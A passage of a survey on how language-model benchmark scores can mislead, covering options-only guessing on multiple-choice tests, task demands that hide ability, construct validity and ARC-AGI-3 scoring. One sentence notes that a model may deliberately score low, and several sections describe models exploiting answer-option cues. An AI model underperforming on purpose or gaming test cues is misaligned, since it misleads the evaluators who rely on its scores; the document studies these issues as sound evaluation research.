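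In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), McCoy and colleagues then examined models that saw both sentences. In ordinary tests, a second sentence that reuses the words of the first usually follows from it. They introduced a test called HANS that includes many pairs in which it does not, so models cannot rely on this cue. For example, "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" does not imply "The judge thanked the lawyer". Models that had done well on the ordinary test tended to get these pairs wrong by answering that the second sentence followed. Fodor cites a similar analysis, which found that BERT, an early family of language models, relied on words such as "all" and "some" and did badly where those words were no help.

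### Multiple-choice tests without the question

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, tried the method on four large language models, showing each one 5 to 25 solved examples and then only the answer options of a new question. The questions came from MMLU, HellaSwag (which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage) and ARC-Challenge (a school science test unrelated to Chollet's puzzles). In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, the model did significantly better than it would have by always choosing the most common answer letter. Llama 2 had the highest score, 58.5% on HellaSwag. People wrote HellaSwag's right answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have given the answers away.

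Newer models can score well above chance from the answer options alone, without solved examples. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) found this in all 12 models it tested, the newest of which was GPT-5, released in August 2025. GPT-5 got 55.7% on the science test, or about 41% after correction for chance. Reasoning before answering raised accuracy in 15 of 36 combinations of model and test when the models saw only the options, and in more than two-thirds when they also saw the question.

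In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone, then tested it on questions it had not been trained on. The last column below shows their results after the correction for chance.

| Test | Blind guessing | Options only, after training | Corrected for chance |
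|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |
| MMMU-Pro (image questions) | 10% | 51% | 46% |

Adding options did not solve the problem. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question instead of MMLU's four, but its makers had GPT-4 Turbo write the extra wrong ones, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that machine-written options are easier to tell apart from right answers. Filtering out bad questions did not reliably help either. Models prompted with only the options score lower on GoldenSwag, a subset of HellaSwag, than on the full test, yet the trained model scored higher on the subset.

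A model got about half the answers on MMMU-Pro right without seeing the images or the questions. A high score on that test is therefore weak evidence that a model can interpret images, unless the evaluator also reports the model's score without the images.

These figures measure how much the right options differ from the wrong ones, but a model without this training would detect less of that difference. Qwen3-4B scored 23% on the MMLU-Pro options without the training and 41% with it. A developer who trains a model on many questions in the style of a test may bring its score closer to the higher figure.

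### Multiple choice against free answers

Asking for a free answer removes the cues in the options, but then someone has to grade the reply. Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching, in which a second model compares the reply with a reference answer. They tested it on hard competition problems from the MATH benchmark, where a program can check answers reliably. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered the problems, and the researchers measured how well each grading method agreed with the program, question by question. On their scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

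| Method of grading | Agreement with the program |
|---|---|
| Choosing among the options | 0.26 |
| Judging each option separately as right or wrong | 0.43 |
| A large model grades the free answer without a reference | 0.72 |
| A small model matches the free answer to a reference | 0.97 |

In 85% of the cases where ordinary multiple choice and the program gave different results, multiple choice gave credit for a problem that the model got wrong when it had to produce the answer itself. Judging each option separately put the model's accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but often gave credit for different problems. The overall figure looked right because errors in the two directions nearly cancelled out.

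People graded the free-form answers to MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. Removing the options from GPQA Diamond lowered scores by more than 20%, and the best model reached only 60%. Some commercial chat models also rose in the ranking, while several models with published weights fell. The 17 models tested included GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 4 Scout, both from April 2025.

Free-answer tests also have weaknesses. Many multiple-choice questions make sense only with their options, and dropping those questions removed more than half of the original set and left a larger share of science and mathematics questions. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether the matcher would mark vague replies as correct, and a grader that accepts wrong answers would also inflate scores.

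*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) reports an even larger gap across 27 models and 15 benchmarks. Every model with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when it saw the options before reasoning than when it answered without them. Working out a rough answer and choosing the nearest option accounted for only about 23% of the questions that reasoning models got right with the options but not without them.

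Some of the gap may instead come from false negatives in the free answers. A program had to find each answer in the model's output and match it to the reference. If a model gave more decimal places than necessary and the extra digits were wrong, the program marked the whole answer wrong. A model choosing among options does not face that task demand.

Raman and colleagues also had models reason about the question first, then showed them the options and asked them to answer immediately with a single letter. Multiple-choice scores then remained a good guide to how well models answered without options. The method works only if the tester can turn off a model's reasoning for the second step, which is not possible with many reasoning models.

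Another experiment replaced the right answer to some questions with "No other option is correct". When this was the right choice, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 picked it only 58% of the time. Some of its failures must have been on questions it could not solve anyway. On others, it may have been relying on the options to find the answer.

### Whether models use the shortcut when they see the question

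A high score on the answer options alone shows that a shortcut exists, but a model may not use it when it also sees the question. A student who could guess an answer from the options may still work it out properly when given the question. Subtracting the options-only score from the full score would therefore mean assuming that the model cannot solve any question it can guess from the options.

Comparing a model's scores with and without the question limits how much of its accuracy could come from cues in the answer options. If a model gets 90% with the question and 50% without it, seeing the question adds 40 points, and the other 50 could come from ability, cues or both. On SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test, Balepur and colleagues found that GPT-5 Mini and two other models scored about the same with and without the question when they answered immediately, so cues could account for nearly all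 of that accuracy. When the models reasoned first, the gap between the two scores widened.

In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) tested directly whether models ignore the question. They searched six commonsense tests for pairs of questions that could share the same two options but had different answers. For example, with the options "the sun" and "the rain", one question might ask what dries wet clothes and the other what fills puddles. Because both questions have the same options, a model that ignores the question should get only half of the answers right.

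Balepur and Rudinger collected 820 such questions and gave them to 12 models, including Llama 2 and Mistral. The models ranked in nearly the same order as on the original tests. The rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.88 with five solved examples in the prompt and 0.91 with ten. They conclude that shortcuts were not the main reason for any model's rank.

This is good evidence about the models' ranks but weaker evidence about their scores. If every model gained about ten points from shortcuts, the order would stay the same and all the scores would be too high. The new questions also had only two options, while the originals had up to eight, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, before the reasoning models that Raman and colleagues found best at exploiting answer options.

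### Working out the missing question

Some models may answer multiple-choice questions correctly without seeing the question itself because they can infer it from the options. In an example from Balepur and colleagues' 2025 paper, the options were oil, coal, trees and aluminium. One model inferred that the question was probably "Which of these is a renewable resource?" and chose trees. This required knowledge of which resources are renewable and of what a school science test is likely to ask.

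On another question, Gemini 2.5 Pro used a cruder method, picking the odd one out. The hidden question asked which object could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, and the model correctly chose the engine because the others belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle and was wrong.

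In their 2024 study, Balepur and colleagues asked models to write a question that fitted the options and then answer it. They examined 50 cases in which Llama 2 reached the right answer on the science test. In 43 of these, one of the options answered the question Llama 2 had written, and 42% of those questions had the same meaning as the original. When Llama 2 chose a wrong answer, its question never matched the original.

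A model might also recover a question because it had seen that question in training. To check for this, the researchers showed models the question with four blank or identical options and asked for the letter of the right answer. The models did little or no better than the baseline, so they had probably not memorised the letters. But this check would miss a model that remembers the wording of an answer, which it could recognise among the real options without knowing the letter.

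The 2025 study looked at what newer models wrote while reasoning from the answer options alone. On the science test, when a model guessed at the missing question, its guess matched the original 83% of the time if it got the answer right and 9% of the time if it got the answer wrong. On MMLU, the figures were 77% and 13%. Shallow cues, such as choosing the "messiest" number, appeared more often in failures than in successes on the science test.

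The gap between 83% and 9% does not prove that guessing the question led to the right answer. A model that picked "trees" for some other reason and then made up a question to justify it would probably also have thought of renewable resources. In one of the researchers' three checks on whether the written reasoning was informative, GPT-5 could tell more than 90% of the time which option a model had chosen by reading its reasoning. This shows the reasoning fits the answer, which would also be true of a justification made up afterwards.

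The results on MMLU offer some independent support. The small model that Chandak and colleagues trained to detect cues in the options scored 39%, while GPT-5 Mini, which had no such training for the experiment, scored 49% on a sample of the same test. GPT-5 Mini may have scored higher because it has more subject knowledge, though its training data may also have included more of the questions.

Working out the question from the answer options takes knowledge and reasoning, but most of these tests are not meant to measure that skill. A model also needs options to work from, and people seldom provide them. Raman and colleagues cite an analysis of shared ChatGPT conversations in which only 7.2% of the tasks resembled multiple-choice questions.

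## The case that task format hides ability

Although answer options can raise a model's score without adding to its ability, other features of a test can lower the score of a model that has the ability. Alan Turing raised this worry in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which proposed testing whether a machine could pass for a human in a written conversation. He conceded that the odds might be weighted too heavily against the machine. A man pretending to be a machine would also do badly, because his slow, inaccurate arithmetic would give him away. Turing then asked whether machines might do something that ought to count as thinking but is very different from what a man does. He considered this a very strong objection but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine passes the test, which leaves open what to conclude about a machine that fails.

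Millière and Rathkopf call it "auxiliary oversight" to assume that a model lacks an ability whenever it fails a test of that ability. Psychologists know well that animals and children can fail tests for other reasons. In the mirror test, researchers put a mark on an animal's body and watch whether it tries to remove the mark when it sees its reflection. An animal may recognise itself but not care about the mark. A bilingual child may do badly on a vocabulary test because words from the other language interfere.

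Millière and Rathkopf distinguish three causes that can hide a language model's ability: task demands, too little computation while the model answers, and interference between its internal mechanisms.

### Asking a model and reading its probabilities

A tester can find out in two ways whether a model distinguishes "Every child has studied" from "Every child have studied". One is to show it both sentences and ask which is better English. The other is to ask nothing and compute how probable the model finds each sentence:

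log p(sentence) = log p(word 1) + log p(word 2 | word 1) + log p(word 3 | words 1 and 2) + …

A language model's grammar can be tested by comparing the probabilities it assigns to two sentences that differ in a single word, only one of which is grammatical. The model already computes these probabilities when it predicts text. It passes if the grammatical sentence gets the higher total. Because only one word differs, the sentences' length and subject can't explain the difference.

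Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the two methods on six models, three from Google's Flan-T5 family, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. In the first of four tasks, the models predicted the last word of 384 simple factual sentences and 222 passages from news articles that appeared after the models' training. In the second, they chose the more plausible ending in 395 pairs such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview". The last two tasks used 735 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The prompt either asked about one sentence at a time or showed both and asked which was better. Hu and Levy worded each question in three ways.

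Reading the probabilities nearly always gave the best results. One exception was the smallest Flan-T5 model, which predicted last words better when prompted to. The models' answers agreed less with their probabilities as the questions became less like plain word prediction. Models that did better than chance were also more accurate when they saw both sentences than when they judged one at a time.

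Linguists had drawn broad conclusions from language models' answers to questions about grammar. Dentella and colleagues asked GPT-3 to judge sentences and concluded that it lacked understanding even of common words. Hu and Levy's results show that wrong answers to such questions are not enough to establish that conclusion, though the results do not refute it.

The linguist Roni Katzir rejects the distinction between competence and performance for language models. He argues that a person who makes a grammatical slip can correct it with more time, but a model's probabilities follow strictly from its design and the text it receives, so its failures are failures of competence. Hu and Levy reply that a model's probabilities for sentences can count as its competence and its answers to questions as its performance. This works well for grammar, because the models learned to predict sentences. It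 would be harder to apply to an ability such as planning a journey, which no single pair of probabilities reveals. Katzir's claim that extra time doesn't help a model has not held up, because reasoning tokens now give models extra time that they can use.

Critics have also used the distinction between competence and performance against language models. In *Language Models as Models of Language*, Millière (2024) describes the common assumption that models capture only how people use language, not the knowledge behind it. A critic who holds this view can't also treat every failure by a model as direct evidence about its competence.

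Two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, OpenAI stopped letting outsiders look up the probabilities of arbitrary tokens in one of its GPT-3.5 models. The models in the study are now outdated, but testers still face this obstacle. When a developer withholds token probabilities, a tester has to ask the model and can't check its answer against them.

### Why small models may lose more

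Task demands hurt younger children's performance more than older children's. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, predicted that they would also hurt less capable models more. They gave high-demand and low-demand versions of four tasks to 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Base models are trained only to continue text, not to follow instructions.

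| Ability | High-demand version | Low-demand version | Did the gap shrink in larger models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning by analogy | Write the digits that complete a pattern | Compare the probabilities of given answers | Yes (p = 0.009) |
| Reflective reasoning | Write the answer to a trick question | Compare the probabilities of the right and the tempting answer | No significant change |
| Word prediction | Answer a question about the next word | Read the probability of the next word | Yes (p = 0.005) |
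| Grammar | Say which of two sentences is better | Compare the probabilities of the sentences | Yes (p = 0.046) |

In one trick question, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer for the coat is $3, and the right one is $1.50. Larger models strongly favored the tempting answers, so they did no better than small ones overall on this task.

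Hu and Frank also tested one model, OLMo 7B, at ten points during its training. On analogies and word prediction, the model showed the ability earlier in the low-demand version of the test. The model size or training stage at which an ability seems to emerge therefore depends partly on how researchers test for it.

Guessing could explain part of the result on the two reasoning tasks. A model that guesses between two answers is right half the time, while a model that has to write the answer is almost never right by luck. Suppose that one model can do 10% of the tasks and another can do 90%, and that each always gets those tasks right. When they write their answers, they score 10% and 90%. When they choose between two answers, and guess on the tasks they can't do, they score 55% and 95%. Hu and Frank measured the gap between the two formats in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to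 wrong answers. That gap is 2.4 for the weaker model and 0.7 for the stronger one. It is smaller for the stronger model, as they predicted, even though neither model has a hidden ability.

The analogy task has more answer options, so lucky guesses are less likely but still possible. Chandak and colleagues saw a similar gap between choosing an answer and writing one, and took it as a sign that multiple choice inflates scores. The same data may contain both false negatives and false positives.

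The other two results don't have this weakness. In the grammar task, a model that guesses gets half of the pairs right in either version, and word prediction has no options to guess from. These two results are the better evidence that task demands hide abilities in small models, although the grammar result only just meets the usual standard of significance (p below 0.05). The grammar gap also barely changed with model size in two families, Pythia and OLMo. All 13 models date from early 2024 or before. If the trend toward smaller gaps in larger models continues, task demands should matter less for today's much larger models, but Hu and Frank tested none of that size.

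### Base models and beliefs

An answer format can completely hide an ability if the model has never learned to follow instructions. A base model given a question may continue with another question, since lists of questions are common on the web. It then gets no credit, even if it could have answered correctly.

Task format may have hidden ability in tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, Van Dijk and colleagues, 2023) compared 11 models with children aged 7 to 10. GPT models with instruction training often did better than the children, while base models mostly failed, even with prompts designed to help them. The researchers suggested that instruction training rewards models for considering another person's perspective. But it also teaches them to answer questions, so the base models may have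 failed partly because they were worse at responding to the test format.

In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) tested models without requiring them to answer in a set format. In one of their stories, Ed puts his keys in the hall and Seana moves them to the study. The story ends with an unfinished sentence, "Ed thinks the keys are in the", and the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to "hall" and "study". The right answer is "hall" if Ed didn't see the move, because he then has a false belief, and "study" if he did. Half of the items end instead with "Ed goes to get the keys from the". The researchers tested 17 open models on 192 items, made up of 16 versions of each of 12 stories.

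They looked most closely at OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, and found none of the stories in that data. The table shows the results for the OLMo 2 base models. The averages combine the true-belief and false-belief cases, so a model that guesses, or always names the same place, gets 50%.

| OLMo 2 base model | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Goes to get", false belief | 25% | 4% | 54% | 83% |
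| "Goes to get", true belief | 77% | 100% | 90% | 75% |
| Average | 51% | 52% | 72% | 79% |
| "Thinks", false belief | 29% | 56% | 94% | 98% |
| "Thinks", true belief | 75% | 69% | 19% | 35% |
| Average | 52% | 63% | 56% | 67% |

With the "goes to get" ending, the largest model was right in most stories of both kinds. It could not have done this by always naming the old place or always the new one, so it must have used some information about what Ed saw. The textbook by van Duijn and colleagues cites the study to support the claim that a base model may have an ability it can't show in the required format. The study supports this only indirectly, because Kouwenhoven and colleagues did not give the same models both formats. Their models are also newer than the 2023 models and may simply be better. Instruction training raised overall accuracy in this study too, even though the models had no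 questions to answer, so it may add more than the ability to follow a format.

The same table contains a false positive. A tester who used only false-belief stories and an ending with the word "thinks" would have found the largest model right 98% of the time. With the same ending, the model was right only 35% of the time when Ed had watched the move. The researchers needed the true-belief stories to show that removing the answer format had not made the test a good one.

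Most people now use instruction-trained models, which rarely answer a question with another question. A narrower format problem remains. A model may give the right answer in a form that the scoring program doesn't recognise, as Raman and colleagues found with numbers that had too many decimal places.

### Giving models the preparation that people get

Comparisons between people and models can go wrong because the two take the test under different conditions. In the sentence "The keys that the man holds are old", the verb "holds" agrees with "man" and "are" agrees with "keys". In the longer sentence "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are old", a plural noun stands between "man" and its verb, and a careless reader might expect "hold".

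In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (2021), Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues tested four language models on sentences of this type. The models were almost perfect when the inner noun and its verb were close together. With three more words between them, accuracy fell below chance. Guessing would have given chance accuracy, so something in the sentences must have led the models to the wrong verb form. The researchers concluded that the models lack the ability to process nested structure as people do.

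In *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* (2023), Andrew Lampinen pointed out that the human subjects had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the test sentences. He gave the models a similar introduction by adding a few examples to their prompt. According to Millière and Rathkopf, the models then matched or outperformed the people, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had seen.

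The examples may have taught the models something instead of revealing what they already knew. A handful of sentences can't teach English grammar, but they might teach a trick, such as looking for the first noun. The human subjects had practice and feedback, though, so the same doubt applies to them. An experimenter could also have made the conditions equal by testing people without preparation. Lampinen's result removes the evidence for a difference between people and models on this test, but it doesn't change the finding that models made mistakes without examples.

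Both studies used models that are now old, but the mismatch depends on the experimenter, not the model, so it can recur with any new system. To prevent it, Burnell and colleagues' framework requires that people and models get the same instructions.

### Letters and tokens

Some tests ask about letters, but language models receive text as tokens. According to *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026), "antidisestablishmentarianism" reaches Anthropic's Claude as about nine tokens and Google's Gemini as five, so neither model receives its 28 letters. In 2024, several chat models became notorious for saying that "strawberry" contains two r's. Many people took this as proof that the models were stupid, though a fluent English speaker who has never learned to read can't count the letters in the word either.

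The popular explanation that tokens hide a word's letters from models may be incomplete. *CharBench* (2025), a set of tests on the letters in English words, found that models' accuracy at counting a letter depended strongly on how often the letter occurred in the word, and less on how the word was split into tokens. If the hidden letters were the main obstacle, the splitting should matter more. The finding suggests that models have trouble with counting itself, which also matters in a dispute over analogies between strings of letters.

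However, *CharBench* compares different ways of splitting words, and the model receives tokens in all of them. A more direct check is to repeat the question with spaces between the letters, so that each letter normally becomes its own token. If the model then counts correctly, the original input had hidden the letters. If it still miscounts, the problem is in the counting.

Current models still receive tokens, but a model that reasons before it answers can often spell the word out and count the letters one by one. A similar mismatch arises when a text-only model has to solve a picture puzzle. Whether a wrong count is a false negative depends on what the tester infers from it. A wrong count is good evidence that the model can't reliably count letters under those conditions, but weak evidence about its ability to reason.

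### Too little computation

Counting a long list also takes many steps, and a model that has to answer at once can perform only a limited number of them. Millière and Rathkopf cite a mathematical result by Merrill and Sabharwal (2024) that the usual type of language model can't solve many problems with long chains of dependent steps in a single pass. When the model writes down an intermediate result, it can read that result in the next pass and continue from there.

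*Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) tested this on two recent models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. One of its tasks, Majority, is to identify which of two symbols is more common in a sequence. With reasoning off or at its minimum, both models quickly fell to chance accuracy as the sequences grew longer. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 was almost perfect on all the tasks, and its token use grew in proportion to the length of the problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro also improved, but its accuracy still fell to about 75% on longer problems, and it used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on a sequence of 101 symbols. On easier tasks, such as finding the largest number in a list, the models could score almost perfectly without reasoning.

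This mismatch has the clearest evidence from recent models of any in this section. A tester who switched off reasoning to save money could conclude that GPT-5.2 cannot tell which of two symbols occurs more often, but that is true only when the model has no reasoning tokens. A cap on output length can have a similar effect.

Writing gives a model extra computation, but it may also help by putting the model's thoughts into words. Geiping and colleagues (2025) separated the two by building a model that can repeat its internal computation any number of times before it writes anything. In one test sentence with a missing word, somebody puts glow sticks into jars and has to buy larger jars because something was too big. The model favoured "jars" as the missing word after a few repetitions, and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more. Its scores on reasoning benchmarks also rose with the number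 of repetitions, so extra computation can help even when the model writes nothing down.

More computation can reveal an ability only if the model has learned to use it, just as pen and paper help with long division only if the student has learned the method. A model that can submit many answers and is told after each one whether it was right, as on the RE-Bench assignments, may instead succeed by brute force. A tester who wants to rule out false negatives can let a model reason at length, but should count only its first answer.

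### Interference between mechanisms

A model may also have a working method for a task and still fail because another process interferes with it. The best evidence comes from small networks that learn modular addition, or addition as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. Nanda and colleagues (2022) examined such a network during training and found that it memorised the sums it had seen and also developed a general method for new ones. The memorised answers continued to spoil its results on new sums until further training removed them. A tester who looked only at its results before then would have concluded that the network had no general method. Zhong and colleagues (2023) found that even fully trained networks can use several methods at once, which may interfere with each other.

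Researchers could take these networks apart because they were tiny and did only one thing. Their experiments show that interference can happen, but not how often it explains the failures of a large language model.

The effect of "thinks" in the stories about Ed might be an example from a larger model. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that people often use "thinks" for wrong beliefs, so the word leads models to expect a contrast with the facts. To test this, they recorded the internal activity of an instruction-trained version of OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters on pairs of stories that differed only in "thinks" or "goes to get". They used the difference between the recordings as a pattern to add to or subtract from the model's activity while it processed a new story. Subtracting the pattern made the model more accurate when Ed had watched the move and the story ended with "thinks".

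Subtracting the pattern made the model more accurate when Ed's belief was true, but less accurate when it was false. The intervention seems to have pushed the model towards the keys' actual place in both kinds of story. The experiment therefore shows that the word strongly affects the model's answers, but not that it hides an ability. To show that, the researchers would have had to find a change that improved accuracy on both kinds of story.

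A model may also score low on purpose, which is a different problem from all three of these causes.

### The objection that any failure can be excused

Defenders of language models can seemingly blame any bad result on task demands, computation or interference. If no result could count against their claim that a model has an ability, the claim would be worthless as science. This objection has some force, because Hu and Frank admit that their notion of a task demand is informal and that psychology has no precise definition either.

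In discussing the grammar experiments, Millière and Rathkopf accept the question about grammar as a task demand because it lowers performance and because the ability to answer questions about sentences is independent of the ability to tell good sentences from bad ones. These two reasons can serve as general conditions for identifying a task demand. Under the first, anyone who blames a task demand for a model's failure has to show that the model does better on a version of the test without it. The second prevents them from making the test easier by removing part of the ability being tested. In Hu and Frank's example of an arithmetic test, using smaller numbers makes the arithmetic easier, whereas replacing a word problem with a plain sum changes only the task demands.

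The two conditions are necessary but not sufficient. A model may do better on the new version because that version is easier to guess. Replacing written answers with multiple choice meets both conditions, since having to write an answer lowers scores and seems independent of the knowledge being tested. Yet some of the improvement comes from luck and from clues in the options. The third condition is that the change must not help a model that lacks the ability. Grammar pairs meet it, because a model that guesses gets half of them right however the tester measures its choice. The false-belief stories meet it only if the tester includes the ones in which Ed watched.

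The second condition also leaves room for disagreement about what belongs to an ability. People who solve an analogy between strings of letters have to keep track of positions in the alphabet, and researchers disagree about whether this is part of reasoning by analogy or only a demand of the test. To settle such cases, Millière and Rathkopf propose that a failure doesn't count against the ability if it comes from parts of the model that contribute nothing to its successes. This criterion is sensible in principle, but to apply it, a researcher has to know which parts of a model do what, and so far that is mostly possible in small models and on narrow tasks.

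It is harder to separate the demands of a task from the ability being tested when that ability is general intelligence than when it is grammar. A linguist can say that knowing English doesn't require answering questions about sentences, because many fluent speakers have never thought about the language's rules. But most people would expect a generally intelligent system to understand an unfamiliar question, follow an instruction about the form of its answer and notice when a problem needs more careful work. If a model fails because it can't do these things, the failure counts against its general intelligence, even if it isn't evidence about the model's grammar or arithmetic. A failure is weaker evidence against general intelligence when it is caused by something the tester controls, such as a cap on reasoning or an input format that hides the letters. For example, a blind person's failure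 to solve a printed puzzle isn't evidence about his ability to reason, and the tester could learn more by reading the puzzle aloud.

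## The case that a score describes a model only under stated conditions

A third view of model testing is that nobody can call a conclusion drawn from a score a false negative or a false positive until the tester has said which ability the conclusion is about and what help the model may have. Similarly, whether a printed puzzle misjudges a blind man depends on what the tester concludes from his failure. The view grew out of psychologists' work on what tests measure. An unusually clear example came in 2026, when one model scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same set of games.

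### What makes a test valid

Psychologists use the word "construct" for the thing a test is meant to measure. A test has construct validity to the extent that evidence supports reading its scores as measurements of that construct. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, argued that this evidence comes from a set of connected predictions, which they called a nomological network. For example, people with diagnosed depression should tend to score high on a test of negative emotions. If a prediction could easily have failed but holds, this reading of the scores becomes more credible.

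Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this standard to language models. They imagine a benchmark called IntelliBench, whose makers claim that it measures general intelligence and cite as evidence that models that do well on other benchmarks also do well on it. If the other benchmarks don't measure intelligence, the agreement counts against the claim. All of them might just track the amount of computation used in training.

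They object even more strongly to giving models tests made for people. A heart-rate monitor attached to a robot arm may show a number, but nobody would take a reading of zero to mean that the robot had died. Psychologists calibrate intelligence tests on a defined group of people, and the scores have their usual meaning only within that group. Before using a test on a different group, they check for measurement invariance, which means that equally able members of both groups have the same chances of giving each answer. In a simple version, the score on question i is

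X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i

where ξ is the test-taker's ability, λ_i is how strongly the question depends on that ability, α_i is a fixed starting level and ε_i is noise. If the test is invariant, α_i and λ_i are the same for people and models.

Both kinds of error would show up in this equation. An answer format that confuses models but not people lowers α_i for models, because they score worse than equally able people. A memorised answer raises α_i and brings λ_i close to zero, because the model gets the question right whatever its ability.

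The clearest failures of invariance that Sühr and colleagues report concern personality, not reasoning. On a common personality questionnaire, people's average scores are near the middle of a five-point scale. Some statements are worded in reverse, so a model that gives the same response to every statement also scores near the middle. A researcher who compared only the averages would conclude that the model had a human-like personality.

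The same check is hard to do for intelligence because it needs a representative sample of models, and Sühr and colleagues admit that nobody knows what such a sample would be. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many are modified copies of a few originals. Sühr and colleagues' argument rules out using a human scale to measure a model's intelligence, but they accept that comparing people and models on the same task can be informative.

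Sühr and colleagues also accept benchmarks as a way of ranking models. When researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, the models' accuracy changed a good deal but their ranking barely changed. Sühr and colleagues add that rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data. Commercial language models are not all trained on the same data, so even their ranking may depend on the test.

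*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) proposes measuring generality instead of intelligence, because researchers don't agree on what intelligence is. It defines a model's generality as its expected performance over a distribution of tasks. This avoids the dispute over defining intelligence, but someone still has to choose the tasks and the conditions under which the model attempts them.

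Dhar and colleagues also propose a finer measure of generality, which is high when a model's successes lie close together on a scale of difficulty. By this measure, a model that could do only the most trivial tasks would be extremely general. The score therefore means little unless the tester also reports how hard the tasks were.

### Intelligence relative to an evaluator

A definition from computer science makes the dependence on the tester explicit. *Pseudointelligence* (Murty, Paradise and Sharma, 2023) starts from a coin toss. If one person tosses a coin and another calls it by eye, the toss is random enough to decide who goes first in a game. If the caller has sensors and a computer that can predict how the coin will land, a toss of the same coin is no longer random enough. Computer scientists call a source of numbers pseudorandom relative to a class of observers if none of them can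 tell it from a truly random source.

Murty and colleagues define intelligence in the same way. An evaluator puts a series of questions to a model, choosing each in the light of the earlier answers, and then accepts or rejects it. The evaluator can't tell the model from the real capability if

|P(evaluator accepts the model) − P(evaluator accepts the capability)| ≤ ε

where the capability is an ideal source of acceptable answers and ε is a small tolerance. Intelligence, for Murty and colleagues, is the ability to learn various capabilities. They therefore apply the term "pseudointelligent" to a learning system whose models pass this test with high probability, for a stated set of capabilities and a stated class of evaluators.

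An ordinary benchmark is a weak evaluator under this definition because a model can score well on it by using simple shortcuts. Murty and colleagues conclude that developers who spend more on building models should also spend more on evaluating them. They also warn that an evaluator derived directly from the trained model can't support a claim that the model is intelligent.

Murty and colleagues say that intelligence is in the eye of the evaluator, but their definition is less relativistic than that sounds, because it uses the same ideal source of answers for every evaluator. A stronger evaluator can therefore expose a model that a weaker one accepted, and a false positive is still a real mistake.

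The definition protects less well against false negatives. Suppose the ideal source gives half of its answers to sums in digits and half in words, while a model always answers in words. An evaluator that accepts only digits will accept half of the ideal source's answers and none of the model's, so it will distinguish the two even though all the model's answers are correct.

The definition also treats a model as a fixed rule that turns questions into answers, so the same language model in two harnesses counts as two models. This describes what happened with ARC-AGI-3.

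### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, the third version of Chollet's test, consists of 135 small video games, 25 of them public. The ARC Prize Foundation uses 55 semi-private games to test commercial models and keeps another 55 fully private for its competition. Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. On each turn, the player presses one of up to five keys, undoes a move or clicks on a cell, then sees how the grid has changed. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help.

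Nobody tells the player what the goal is or what the keys do. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, and rely only on basic ideas such as objects, gravity and symmetry. An easy opening level introduces the controls, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers had a program play at random for a million steps to check that it would not beat any level after the first, so blind guessing adds very little to a score.

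Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. When the Foundation says that humans can solve all of the games, it means that each game met this standard, not that a typical person can solve them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records of play that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

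### Scoring by actions

The score measures how efficiently a player learns, not just whether the player wins. For each completed level, it compares the number of actions the model took, a, with a human baseline, h:

level score = (h / a)²

The baseline is roughly the median number of actions taken by the testers who completed the level. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. A cap limits the credit for using fewer actions than the baseline. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last is worth a third. Only moves in the game count as actions, with no limit on how long a model may reason between them.

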